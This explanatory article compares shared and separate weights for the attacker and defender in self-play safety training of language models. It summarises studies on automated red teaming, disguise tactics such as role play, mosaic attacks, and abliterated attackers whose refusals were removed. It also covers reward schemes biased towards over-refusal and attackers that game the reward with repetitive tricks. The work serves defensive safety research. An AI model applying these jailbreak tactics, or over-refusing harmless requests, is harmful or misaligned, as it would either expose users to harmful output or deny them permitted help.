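# Shared or separate weights for attacker and defender in adversarial self-play training

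## What does it mean for an attacker and a defender to share weights?

Adversarial self-play training is a method of making a language model harder to misuse. During training, the model plays both an attacker, which writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and a defender, which answers them. A judge, usually another language model, labels the prompts and answers as harmful or harmless, and both roles learn from those labels. Developers mostly want the defender, which is the model they would deploy, and use the attacker to give it practice.

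A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In some self-play systems, the attacker and defender share one set of weights, and an instruction in the prompt assigns the model its role. In others, each role has its own weights. Research groups have published both designs since 2025, and they disagree about which produces the safer model.

### Red teaming with a learned attacker

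Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. It began in US military simulations of the 1960s, which tried to anticipate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). For AI, *STAR* (2024) adopts the definition of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which describes red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure.

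At first, people did much of this work by hand. Anthropic released 38,961 attacks on its models with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). But human attackers are expensive, and a model can learn to refuse every prompt in a fixed set and still fail when one is reworded. Perez, Huang and colleagues automated the process in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). One language model wrote questions, the target model answered them, and a classifier decided whether each answer was offensive. The classifier had the same role as the judge in later systems.

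Such an attacker improves through reinforcement learning. The model writes an output, the judge's verdict becomes a number (the reward), and a small change to the weights makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Nobody has to supply an example of a good attack. Before any training, the attacker of Perez and colleagues drew an offensive reply with 3.7% of half a million questions. After reinforcement learning, with only a weak penalty for drifting from its original behaviour, it succeeded more than 40% of the time. Its questions had also become repetitive, because the reward was for success and the attacker had settled on something that succeeded. About 78% of them contained the word "invisible", typically asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible.

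### Games and equilibria

In that experiment the target stayed fixed. Once the defender learns too, the two sides are playing a game, because each side's best move depends on what the other is doing. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) gives a simple example. Its judge scores each answer from 1 (a refusal or a safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance with the harmful request). The attacker's reward is the score minus one, divided by four, and the defender's reward is one minus the attacker's, so a score of 4 gives the attacker 0.75 and the defender 0.25. The rewards add up to one rather than zero, but this doesn't change how either side should play.

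A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both players are at equilibrium when each picks at random with equal odds. For the red-teaming game, write $V(\pi_A, \pi_D)$ for the defender's average reward when the attacker follows strategy $\pi_A$ and the defender follows $\pi_D$. The attacker wants $V$ low and the defender wants it high. The pair $(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*)$ is an equilibrium if, for every alternative $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$,

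$$V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D) \;\le\; V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*) \;\le\; V(\pi_A, \pi_D^*).$$

The left-hand inequality means that the defender cannot do better by changing only its own strategy, and the right-hand one means the same for the attacker. This is attractive for safety because no cleverer attacker can lower an equilibrium defender's score, at least as the judge scores it. However, training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

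### Self-play, from checkers to safety training

In self-play, a model learns by playing against itself or copies of itself, so its opponent is always at about the right level. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, describes this as a curriculum in which the learner starts against an equally unskilled opponent and faces harder problems as it improves. A well-matched opponent matters because reinforcement learning works by comparing outcomes. If every attack fails, or every attack succeeds, all the outputs earn the same reward and the update has no basis for favoring some over others.

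The idea is nearly as old as machine learning. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a program could learn to play better than its author in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. He had little success getting the program to learn while it played both sides, so he split it into two players. Alpha adjusted its scoring formula after every move, while Beta kept one formula for the whole game and took over Alpha's whenever Alpha won. In the 1990s TD-Gammon, a neural network for backgammon, came close to the best human players after 1.5 million games against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then used a single, continually updated network to guide both players' moves, and their program AlphaZero overtook a champion chess engine after four hours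 of training. Red teaming in 2022 instead trained a separate attacker against a fixed target. In 2025, Self-RedTeam, the system Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, combined red teaming with single-model self-play. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* also uses a single model, and the approach is now established enough that *DACE* (2026), a later method for training attacker and defender against each other, uses Self-RedTeam as a baseline.

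Board games are weaker evidence for sharing weights in safety training than they appear to be, because an attacker and a defender do different jobs. In chess, White and Black do the same job, so nearly everything a network learns on one side of the board is useful on the other. Some knowledge should still carry over between attacker and defender, since a model that can disguise a harmful request may be better at recognising one. But the attacker has to write the sort of text that safety training teaches a model to avoid. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that the safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, refused to write attacks at all. They accept that one model may sensibly play both teacher and student in mathematics, where the two roles share a goal, but argue that red teaming is different.

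### Four arrangements, from most to least shared

In the most complete form of sharing, a single set of weights plays both roles, with an instruction specifying the role on each turn. On the attacker's turn, the model receives the attacker's instruction and a seed prompt, which is a plain request to disguise. On the defender's turn, the same model receives the defender's instruction and the disguised prompt. The roles differ only in their input text, so any update made for one role also changes the weights used by the other.

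Attacker and defender can be partly separated by freezing a base model and giving each role its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the fixed ones. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-16 update needs two matrices with 4,096 × 16 numbers each, or about 131,000 in total, less than 1% as many. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses this design in its system, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, with adapters that add roughly 1% to 3% to the size of the base model. The two roles still share almost all their weights, so both start with the base model's knowledge of attacks and its gaps, but training changes only their separate adapters.

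An attacker and a defender can be two full models that share only their starting weights. In their system AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues start both roles from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and train two models with no shared parameters. In their Llama experiments, the two models share slightly less, since they come from one family but start from different weights. The ordinary Llama would not write attacks, so the researchers started the attacker from an "abliterated" Llama, a version whose refusals someone had removed.

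Two models of different families, such as a Llama attacker and a Qwen defender, share neither weights nor a starting point, though developers train most large models on overlapping collections of public text. Liu and colleagues use an attacker of roughly this sort, X-Teaming, to test their Qwen defenders but not to train them. In this attack framework, OpenAI's GPT-4o plans the attack and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model carries it out, so only the planner comes from a different family than the defenders.

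In all four arrangements of the weights, the attacker and defender can share seed prompts and a judge. La Malfa and colleagues, for instance, draw their seeds from the same collection as Liu and colleagues and use the same judge, a safety classifier named WildGuard. A shared judge's mistakes affect both roles even when their weights are separate. Perez and colleagues had already warned that a classifier's false negatives can hide failure modes. If the judge labels some kind of harmful answer as harmless, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and the defender gets no penalty for giving it.

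### Co-training is not the same as sharing

Self-RedTeam both co-trains its attacker and defender and has them share weights, but these are separate choices. Co-training means that both sides keep learning; *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes it as joint optimisation in which each side continuously adapts to the other. Sharing means that both roles run on the same weights, so anything one role learns changes the weights the other uses. AdvGame co-trains two models with separate weights. In Perez and colleagues' work, the untrained attacker and the chatbot it attacked shared weights without co-training. Both were Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, under different prompts, and neither side learned anything.

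| | Both roles learn | One role learns, or neither |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Liu and colleagues; *Be Your Own Red Teamer* | Perez and colleagues, untrained attacker |
| Separate trained weights | Paulus and colleagues; La Malfa and colleagues | Perez and colleagues, attacker trained by reinforcement learning |

Liu and colleagues compare self-play with training an attacker alone against a fixed defender, and with training a defender alone on a fixed set of attacks. Self-play differs from both baselines in two ways, because the opponent keeps changing and one set of weights learns both roles. They credit the changing opponent for self-play's better results, which is plausible, but beating these baselines cannot establish that, and certainly not that sharing weights helped. To test sharing, an experiment must train the attacker and defender together in both conditions and vary only whether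 they share weights. La Malfa and colleagues come close by adapting the Self-RedTeam code to train two adapters, but the amount trained also differs, since Self-RedTeam trains the whole model and the adapters are a small fraction of its size.

Sharing weights also means that training one role changes the other. In co-training with separate weights, a developer can freeze the attacker for a while and train only the defender. If the weights are shared, the only way to hold the attacker fixed is to keep an old copy of the model, much as Samuel did with Beta, and the developer then has two sets of weights again.

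### The trade-off

Sharing weights saves memory, because a developer who trains one model in both roles stores and updates only one set of weights. Liu and colleagues report that self-play needed no more GPU memory than training the defender alone, while two full models need roughly twice as much for weights and training state. Sharing also tends to keep the roles matched in skill, since each can draw on whatever the other's training put into the weights. The match is less close than in chess, as the refusing Llama shows, but even La Malfa and colleagues, who argue against full sharing, grant that it improves stability and performance.

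Giving the attacker its own weights is meant to make it independent of the defender. Paulus and colleagues argue that sharing weights entangles the two objectives and biases which attacks the attacker explores, and that in the worst case the attacker declines to attack. They also argue that a model that will write harmful attacks when prompted correctly is unsafe to deploy as the defender. La Malfa and colleagues worry that the attacks could stop putting any pressure on the defender, because each update that strengthens one role can weaken the other. Both arguments assume that an attacker with its own weights is independent, which is only partly true when attacker and defender began as the same model.

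## How does one model train as both attacker and defender?

In a full round of Self-RedTeam training, the model rewrites a seed prompt as the attacker, answers that rewrite as the defender, and receives a separate reward for each text. After a batch of rounds, the algorithm uses both the rewrites and the answers to update the model's single set of weights. Liu and colleagues trained five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models this way, with 3 to 14 billion parameters each, and stopped each run after 200 training steps.

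### From seed prompt to reward

The seeds come from WildJailbreak, a large collection of harmful and harmless prompts in plain and disguised versions. Liu and colleagues took 26,000 plain ones, half harmful and half harmless. A harmful seed might be a request for a program that deletes government files, and its harmless counterpart a request for a program that reads public ones. The attacker rewrites half the seeds of each kind. The rest go straight to the defender, so it practises on plain prompts as well as disguised ones.

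The attacker's instruction depends on the seed. For a harmful seed, the model must keep the original intent while writing a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets past a model's safety training. For a harmless seed, it must write a harmless prompt that resembles a jailbreak.

As attacker, the model reasons in a marked-off passage before it writes the prompt. The algorithm removes this passage before giving the prompt to the defender, and the judge ignores it too. One model plays both roles, so the reasoning is hidden only in the sense that it is missing from the defender's input. The defender also reasons privately before giving a public answer.

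The judge, WildGuard, now gives three yes-or-no labels. It decides whether the attacker's prompt is harmful, whether the defender's answer is harmful, and whether that answer is a refusal. The labels, together with a check on the format, determine the rewards:

| Part of the reward | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of the answer | Plus if harmful, minus if not | The reverse |
| Refusal | The reverse of the defender's | Plus for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, minus otherwise |
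| Format | Plus if reasoning and prompt are properly separated, minus if not | Plus if reasoning and answer are properly separated, minus if not |
| Faithfulness | Plus if the rewrite is as harmful or harmless as its seed, minus if not | None |

The first two parts are zero-sum between attacker and defender. The other two constrain their behavior. Without the faithfulness term, the attacker could turn a harmless seed into a harmful request, and the defender would see fewer of the harmless prompts it needs.

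### One round in numbers

Suppose every reward value is 1. The seed is harmful, the attacker disguises it, and the judge still labels the rewrite harmful. The defender falls for the disguise and gives a harmful answer. Both texts follow the format. Adding the parts in the order of the table gives

$$R_A = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, \qquad R_D = -1 - 1 + 1 = -1.$$

The defender receives two penalties for the same answer, one because the answer is harmful and one because it should have been a refusal. The defender earns a positive point only for format.

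The update treats both texts in the same way, as something the model wrote in response to an input. Let $x_A$ be the attacker's instruction together with the seed, and $a$ the attacker's text. Let $x_D$ be the defender's instruction together with the rewritten prompt, and $d$ the defender's text. Leaving aside some refinements, such as a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, this round contributes

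$$g = u_A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x_A) \;+\; u_D \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(d \mid x_D).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and each $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction to change them to make that text more likely. The multipliers $u_A$ and $u_D$ measure how far above or below average each text scored. Self-RedTeam computes them separately for each role. If attackers averaged 1 in this batch and defenders averaged 2, the rewrite scored 3 points above average and the answer 3 points below, so $u_A$ is positive and $u_D$ is negative.

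The step therefore makes this rewrite more likely when the model has the attacker's instruction, and this answer less likely when it has the defender's. Both terms use the same $\theta$ because there is only one set of weights. In a real run, each step adds up such terms over a mixed batch of attacker and defender texts from many rounds. Each text gets credit only for its own role's reward, so the attacker's success does not directly make the harmful answer more likely.

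### Why half the seeds are harmless

If all the seeds were harmful, a defender could win by refusing everything. Refusing a harmful prompt scores 3 points, the defender's maximum, so a model that refused every request would score 3 in every round. Training would not push it to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

Harmless seeds change this because refusing a harmless prompt earns the defender only 1 point, while answering it properly earns 3. If half the prompts are harmless, a defender that always refuses averages 2 points, and one that can tell the two kinds apart averages 3. The attacker earns 2 points when the defender mistakenly refuses a harmless prompt and none when the defender answers it. The attacker therefore has a reason to look for harmless requests that sound dangerous, which are the ones an over-cautious model gets wrong.

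The scheme is biased towards refusal. If the defender gives a harmless answer to a harmful prompt without refusing, perhaps by discussing the topic in general terms, it earns 1 point, the same as for a mistaken refusal. The exception is when the judge counts the answer as a refusal.

These rewards don't measure the quality of an answer. To protect ordinary chat ability, Liu and colleagues add supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. They use 30,000 examples generated by the starting model and add the resulting gradient to the same update. On Qwen2.5-14B, self-play alone cut the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, from 36.9% to 21.0%. With the added examples, the win rate was 38.1%. The examples also weakened the safety training, as the attack success rates below show.

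### What the ablations compare

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to see what that part contributes. The main baseline here is defender-only training on a fixed set of prompts. Liu and colleagues tested the resulting models on WildJailbreak's disguised prompts, which they had kept out of training. For Qwen2.5-14B they found:

| Training | Attack success rate | Share of harmless disguised prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
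|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.742 | 0.992 | 36.9% |
| Defender-only | 0.514 | 0.983 | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 0.272 | 0.955 | 21.0% |
| Defender-only with supervised fine-tuning | 0.505 | 0.988 | 35.5% |
| Self-play with supervised fine-tuning | 0.372 | 0.969 | 38.1% |
| Self-play without hidden reasoning | 0.308 | 0.948 | 37.7% |

When both methods included supervised fine-tuning, self-play led to about a quarter fewer successful attacks than defender-only training (a rate of 0.372 versus 0.505), with little increase in over-refusal. The gap in successful attacks was wider without supervised fine-tuning.

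However, the two groups of models seem to have trained on different prompts. As Liu and colleagues describe their data, only runs with an active attacker include rewritten prompts, so the defender-only baseline apparently trained on plain prompts alone but was tested on disguised ones. Some of self-play's advantage may come from having seen any disguised prompts, which a fixed collection could have provided. To test whether a changing opponent helps, one would want a third model, trained on the same number of disguised prompts from an attacker that had stopped learning. Self-play also trained on 50% more texts, because the attacker's rewrites count as training samples.

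The advantage is also less consistent than the headline comparison suggests. On Qwen2.5-7B, self-play with supervised fine-tuning again beat its defender-only counterpart on WildJailbreak, 0.489 to 0.566 (lower is better). But the two were nearly level on the disguised prompts of HarmBench, another standard test (0.161 and 0.159). Defender-only training was slightly ahead on a set of "do anything now" prompts, which tell a model to play a character without rules (0.214 to 0.222). The clearest gains at this size were on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the seeds. At 14 billion parameters, self-play beat defender-only training on HarmBench, 0.064 to 0.084.

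Hidden reasoning mattered most for Llama. It raised the share of WildJailbreak's harmless disguised prompts that the self-play version of Llama 3.1 8B answered from 52.8% to 85.2%, and supervised fine-tuning raised it further to 93.6%. The case for hidden reasoning is much weaker for Qwen2.5-14B, where the version without it resisted attacks better than the full recipe and was almost as good at chat, though it refused slightly more harmless prompts.

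WildGuard also scored several of the tests, so a defender might have learned to satisfy WildGuard specifically. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and still used WildGuard for scoring. Eight of the eleven safety measures improved over the version trained with WildGuard, which is good evidence that the gains don't come only from satisfying one judge. The two measures that got worse both tested answering harmless prompts, and the changes were small. Self-play also made three outside attack methods succeed less often, as scored by other judges.

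### More varied attacks, within limits

To see whether self-play also makes attacks more varied, Liu and colleagues sampled about 250 attacks each from a self-play model and their attacker-only baseline trained against a fixed defender, both near the end of training. GPT-4o then assigned each attack to one of 35 known tactics.

The attacker trained against a fixed opponent used a single tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed context, in 86.3% of its attacks. Under self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. The most common were playing down the request with milder wording (29.8%), adding context (27.6%) and leaving the harm implied (24.4%). This is consistent with how the two games work. A trick that works once against a fixed defender keeps working, as questions about being invisible did for Perez and colleagues' attacker. A defender that is still learning gradually learns to resist each trick,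 so repeating it earns less reward.

The self-play attacker still used a fairly narrow range of tactics. Its three most common tactics made up about 82% of its attacks and its top five about 99%, so it rarely or never used some 30 others. Liu and colleagues also calculate an effective number of tactics, meaning how many equally common tactics would give the same variety. They report 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for the attacker trained alone. Self-play therefore made the attacks considerably more varied, but the defender still had very little practice against most of the tactics.

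The evidence that self-play produces novel attacks is weaker than the evidence that it produces varied ones. Liu and colleagues measure novelty by perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability. An untrained Llama's perplexity on the attacks was 24.74 after self-play with supervised fine-tuning, compared with 8.62 for a baseline. Their discussion of results attributes the 8.62 to the attacker trained alone, but their detailed table attributes it to the untrained model's own attacks. If the table is right, the result shows only that training changed how the attacker writes, not that self-play found newer attacks than training against a fixed defender would have. Awkward or garbled writing also raises perplexity.

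### The missing comparison

None of these experiments includes an attacker with its own weights that learns alongside the defender. The additional experiments in the paper's Appendix D do not include one either. They repeat the ablations on the other four models, compare self-play with two other safety methods, and examine training time and the attacks themselves. The results therefore support co-training, subject to the doubt about plain prompts, but give no reason to prefer shared weights over separate ones. The variety of attacks is not a reason either, since a separate attacker facing a learning defender would also have to keep changing its tactics.

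Using a single model saves memory and lets Liu and colleagues study whether the model can find and correct its own blind spots. They suggest that this may be better than overfitting to an external attacker. The hypothesis is reasonable, but testing it would require the comparison they leave out.

### Safety Self-Play and its memory of failures

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* also trains a single model, and it does include such a comparison. Its method, Safety Self-Play, uses rounds much like Self-RedTeam's, with a harmful goal as the seed. A setting called $\lambda$ controls how heavily the attacker's reward counts.

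The training data consist of 5,000 harmful goals and no harmless ones. The judge's 1-to-5 score is the only source of reward, so nothing penalises over-refusal. Self-RedTeam uses harmless seeds to prevent over-refusal.

Safety Self-Play adds a memory of past failures, because the researchers worried that a model trained only on its latest rounds would forget how to handle earlier attacks. The system keeps two pools. When an attack earns a reward below 0.5, its goal goes into the attacker's pool for another try. When an answer earns less than 0.5, the prompt that led to it goes into the defender's pool. The two rewards add up to one, so each new round adds to exactly one pool, unless the judge gives the middle score of 3.

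The system then chooses which failures to replay by giving each stored item a priority:

$$\text{priority}_i = (1 - \bar r_i) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i + 1}}.$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the item's latest reward, $n_i$ is the number of times the system has replayed it, $N$ is the number of items in the pool, and $c$ is $\sqrt 2$. The first term gives higher priority to items with worse failures, and the second to items with fewer replays. In a pool of 80, an item with a reward of 0.25 and no replays has a priority of about 3.7, while a complete failure, with a reward of 0, has a priority of only about 2.0 after eight replays. The rule thus spreads practice across the pool before returning to the hardest cases. After each replay, the current model's reward replaces the old one, and an item that reaches 0.5 leaves the pool.

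Both pools grew to about 80 items by step 75 and then stayed near that size, as newer failures replaced most of the early ones. Without the pools, the two roles' rewards swung around 0.5 with no lasting progress, but with them, both rewards tended to rise. One side's gain is the other's loss within any single round, so the two averages probably cover partly different rounds, because the attacker retries old goals while the defender retries old prompts.

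### Its results and a test of sharing

Safety Self-Play training cut the success rates of six established attack methods on Qwen2.5-7B from between 38.6% and 94.5% to between 1.3% and 3.0%. The researchers counted any score of 3 or more as a success and tested on goals not used in training. Results on three other models were similar, though some attacks on Vicuna and Mistral still worked more than 8% of the time. When the trained model acted as the attacker, its prompts drew harmful answers from GPT-4o for 59% of goals, about as often as prompts from Jailbreak-R1, a dedicated attack system. Its prompts were also about as varied, although Safety Self-Play, unlike Jailbreak-R1, does not explicitly reward variety.

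As safety improved, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 79.5 to 72.6, and its score on the coding test HumanEval fell from 84.8 to 78.0. The paper describes capabilities as well preserved, which is fair compared with the other defences it tested but generous compared with the original model. In Self-RedTeam's experiments, the same model's MMLU score barely changed.

The Qwen model trained with Safety Self-Play refused 25.3% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, while the four other defences in that comparison refused between 29.6% and 36.2%. But the paper gives no figure for the untrained model, so we can't tell how many of those refusals the training caused.

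The paper's ablations bear directly on shared weights. In one of them, the researchers split the attacker and defender into two independent models and kept training them against each other. In the others, they removed the replay pools, or kept the pools but chose items from them at random. Averaged over the six attack methods, the success rates were:

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Vicuna-7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 8B |
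|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, one model | 2.0% | 6.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| Random choice of replays | 4.2% | 8.4% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| No replay | 5.1% | 9.4% | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| Two separate models | 6.2% | 11.3% | 5.9% | 8.0% |

Separate models did worst every time, and by this measure sharing weights mattered more than the replay system that the paper presents as a main contribution. On every model, each individual attack also succeeded less often when a single model played both roles. Self-RedTeam lacks this kind of experiment.

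This is not yet strong evidence, though. The paper describes the two-model run in only two sentences, which do not say whether the researchers adjusted the training settings for it. A single model learns from both attack and defence texts, so if the number of rounds was the same, each separate model learned from only half as many. The shared defender might have done better because it had more training. The Vicuna figures also contain an error, since the paper gives the full system's success rate against one attack as 5.1% in its main results and 10.1% in the ablation. The lower number would increase the single model's lead, so the error does not explain that lead, but the versions differ by only a few percentage points, so a five-point error matters.

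## How are the two roles trained when their weights are separate?

The Safety Self-Play experiments used separate models only as a control. Five other systems use separate weights as their main design: AdvGame, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, MAGIC, TriPlay-RL and a system for defending against attacks spread over several messages. Separate weights also let a developer give each role its own starting model, reward and training schedule. Most of the five do some of this, so they usually differ from single-model self-play in more than the weights.

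### Which weights each update changes

Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play departs least from Self-RedTeam. La Malfa and colleagues kept its instructions, objective, judge and even mix of harmful and harmless seeds, and changed which weights the training adjusts. The frozen base model's weights are $\theta$, the attacker's adapter is $\phi_A$ and the defender's is $\phi_D$. With $a$ for the attacker's text and $d$ for the defender's, the two objectives are

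$$J_A(\phi_A \mid \phi_D) = \mathbb{E}\,[R_A(a,d)], \qquad J_D(\phi_D \mid \phi_A) = \mathbb{E}\,[R_D(a,d)].$$

The base model generates $a$ with the attacker's adapter switched on and $d$ with the defender's. Both adapters affect both averages, because an attack's success depends on the defender. The bar marks the adapter that stays fixed while the other is trained.

Take the Self-RedTeam round in which the attack scored 3 points above average and the answer 3 points below. Both texts changed the same weights there. With adapters, that single update becomes two:

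$$\Delta\phi_A \propto u_A \,\nabla_{\phi_A} \log \pi_{\theta,\phi_A}(a \mid x_A), \qquad \Delta\phi_D \propto u_D \,\nabla_{\phi_D} \log \pi_{\theta,\phi_D}(d \mid x_D).$$

One update changes only the attacker's adapter, to make the attack more likely, and the other changes only the defender's, to make the bad answer less likely. Neither update changes $\theta$. The roles influence each other only through the text they exchange, since the defender learns from the prompts the attacker writes. Over a whole run this influence is large, and training against a different attacker would have given the defender different weights.

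Separate adapters also let each role have its own training settings. La Malfa and colleagues train the defender with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and the attacker with 1 × 10⁻⁶, so the same gradient moves the defender's adapter three times as far. After training, a developer can deploy the base model with only the defender's adapter, whereas a single model trained in both roles has no separate attacker component to remove.

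*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen et al., 2026) extends this design to mosaic attacks, which break a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. For example, someone who wants a scam letter might ask how banks word their notices, then how to make a reminder sound urgent, and then for a paragraph asking a customer to confirm some details. A defender that looks at one message at a time may answer all of them. The system again freezes a base model and trains one adapter per role. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion weights, the adapters have 30 to 70 million in total.

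AdvGame, MAGIC and TriPlay-RL use whole models instead. In AdvGame and MAGIC, the attacker and the defender are two models that share no trained weights. TriPlay-RL has three models because it also trains the judge.

### The case for an independent attacker

Several designers separate the weights because they expect the two roles' updates to conflict. La Malfa and colleagues argue that such conflicts in shared weights weaken the attacks, and La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues want to stop the gradients from interfering directly. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, write that a single model "inevitably leads to gradient conflicts". Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, argue for three roles because they object to training any one role in isolation and to relying on a fixed judge, not because they find a fault in shared weights.

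Paulus and colleagues object more broadly that sharing weights entangles the two roles' objectives and biases exploration. Exploration could become biased because training the defender makes some kinds of harmful text less likely, and the attacker, which has the same weights, then writes less of it too. The attacks become tamer, but the defender may be no better at handling the ones that have disappeared.

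The evidence that an attacker may refuse altogether comes from the safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B, which refused because of how Meta had trained it before self-play began. A separate attacker that started from the same weights would have refused too. Starting the attacker from an abliterated Llama, which had its refusals removed, solved the problem, and separate weights made that possible. A developer who trains one model for both roles can't easily do the same, because the defender would also start without refusals, which nobody would want.

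Wen and colleagues ran into the same refusals with Llama 3.1 8B, so they trained the attacker on examples before self-play began. They used SorryBench, a set of 440 plain harmful requests and 8,800 disguised versions made with 20 techniques, such as role play and persuasion. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro added the reasoning that leads from each plain request to its disguised version, and Qwen2.5-Max disguised another 20,000 harmless requests. The attacker learned to imitate these examples through supervised fine-tuning, while the defender started as an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

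This preparation probably makes MAGIC's attacker much stronger at the start, but it complicates comparison with Self-RedTeam. If MAGIC's defender is safer, the cause could be the separate weights or the thousands of worked examples of jailbreaking. Researchers could fine-tune a shared model on the same examples, but that would also train its defender on them.

TriPlay-RL needs less preparation. Tan and colleagues start from Qwen3 models and put one example of a disguise in the attacker's prompt. They combine 200 harmful requests from HarmBench with nine techniques to make 1,800 starting prompts.

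Paulus and colleagues also see a risk in deploying a model that can write attacks. Separate weights reduce this risk because training the attacker doesn't update the defender, but they don't remove abilities the defender already had. In their Qwen experiments, both roles start from Qwen2.5-7B, which can already write attacks when asked. The defender's training may teach it to decline such requests, but separate weights alone don't guarantee that it will.

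### Comparing outputs instead of scoring them

Most of these systems score each text on its own, while AdvGame's judge compares two texts and picks the better one. Paulus and colleagues chose comparisons because language models are poor at giving consistent numerical scores and better at choosing between two options. They also expect comparisons to be harder for the players to exploit.

The attacker produces two rewrites of each seed, and the defender answers each rewrite twice. For each rewrite, the judge picks the answer that is better from the defender's point of view. It then compares the two rewrites using those answers. A rewrite that works only half the time is therefore likely to be judged on an answer where it failed.

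The better answer is one that complies if the seed is harmless and deflects if it is harmful. Deflecting here means offering safe information on a related subject. The judge assesses the answers against the original seed, so a clever disguise shouldn't mislead it about the purpose of the attacker's prompt.

The judge also checks that each rewrite keeps the seed's meaning. A rewrite that fails this check always loses to one that passes, and if both fail, the preference between them is random. The preference between the defender's two answers to an unfaithful rewrite is also random, because there is no way to tell whether the defender should have complied.

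Each model has its own objective. Write $\rho$ for the attacker and $\pi$ for the defender, $s$ for the seed, $c$ for its class (harmful or harmless), $x$ for the rewrite and $y$ for the answer. Then the two objectives are

$$\max_\rho \; \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{att}} - \beta \log \frac{\rho(x \mid c,s)}{\rho_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c,s)}\right], \qquad \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{def}} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

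The second term in each is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which keeps the text readable. The attacker and defender have separate references. If they shared a single safety-trained model, they would normally share one reference too, and the penalty would pull the attacker back towards a model that tends not to attack.

AdvGame's main version does not train on numerical rewards. It relies on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the defender's loss is

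$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the defender still matches its reference, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The bracket becomes log 4, or about 1.39, and with $\beta = 0.1$, the value Paulus and colleagues use, the loss falls to about 0.63. The attacker's loss has the same form, with pairs of rewrites in place of answers.

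Nothing about comparisons requires separate weights. A single model could learn from the same pairs, using one loss for each role.

### Why AdvGame doesn't negate the defender's reward

Paulus and colleagues argue that giving the attacker the negative of the defender's reward, as in a zero-sum game, makes the attacker's job too easy, because a defender can do badly in many ways, most of them unrelated to safety. In their example, the defender outputs gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a compliant answer, so the defender scores badly and a zero-sum attacker scores well.

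AdvGame instead makes each role's goal depend on whether the seed is harmful. The defender should deflect on a harmful seed and comply on a harmless one, and the attacker's goal is to get the opposite response. The attacker therefore succeeds by making the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

The difference is easiest to see with numbers, though AdvGame itself uses comparisons. Suppose the seed is harmful, and an answer scores 1 for a good deflection or 0 otherwise, and separately 1 for compliance or 0 otherwise:

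| Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward if negated | Attacker's reward if swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful compliance | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the negated reward, the attacker gets as much for making the defender produce gibberish as for a real jailbreak. If confusing the defender is easier than persuading it, training will favour confusion, and the defender will mainly practise staying coherent. With the swapped reward, the attacker gets no more for gibberish than for a deflection. The two rewards also no longer add up to a constant, since they total 1 for a deflection or for compliance but 0 for gibberish, so both sides have a reason to avoid it.

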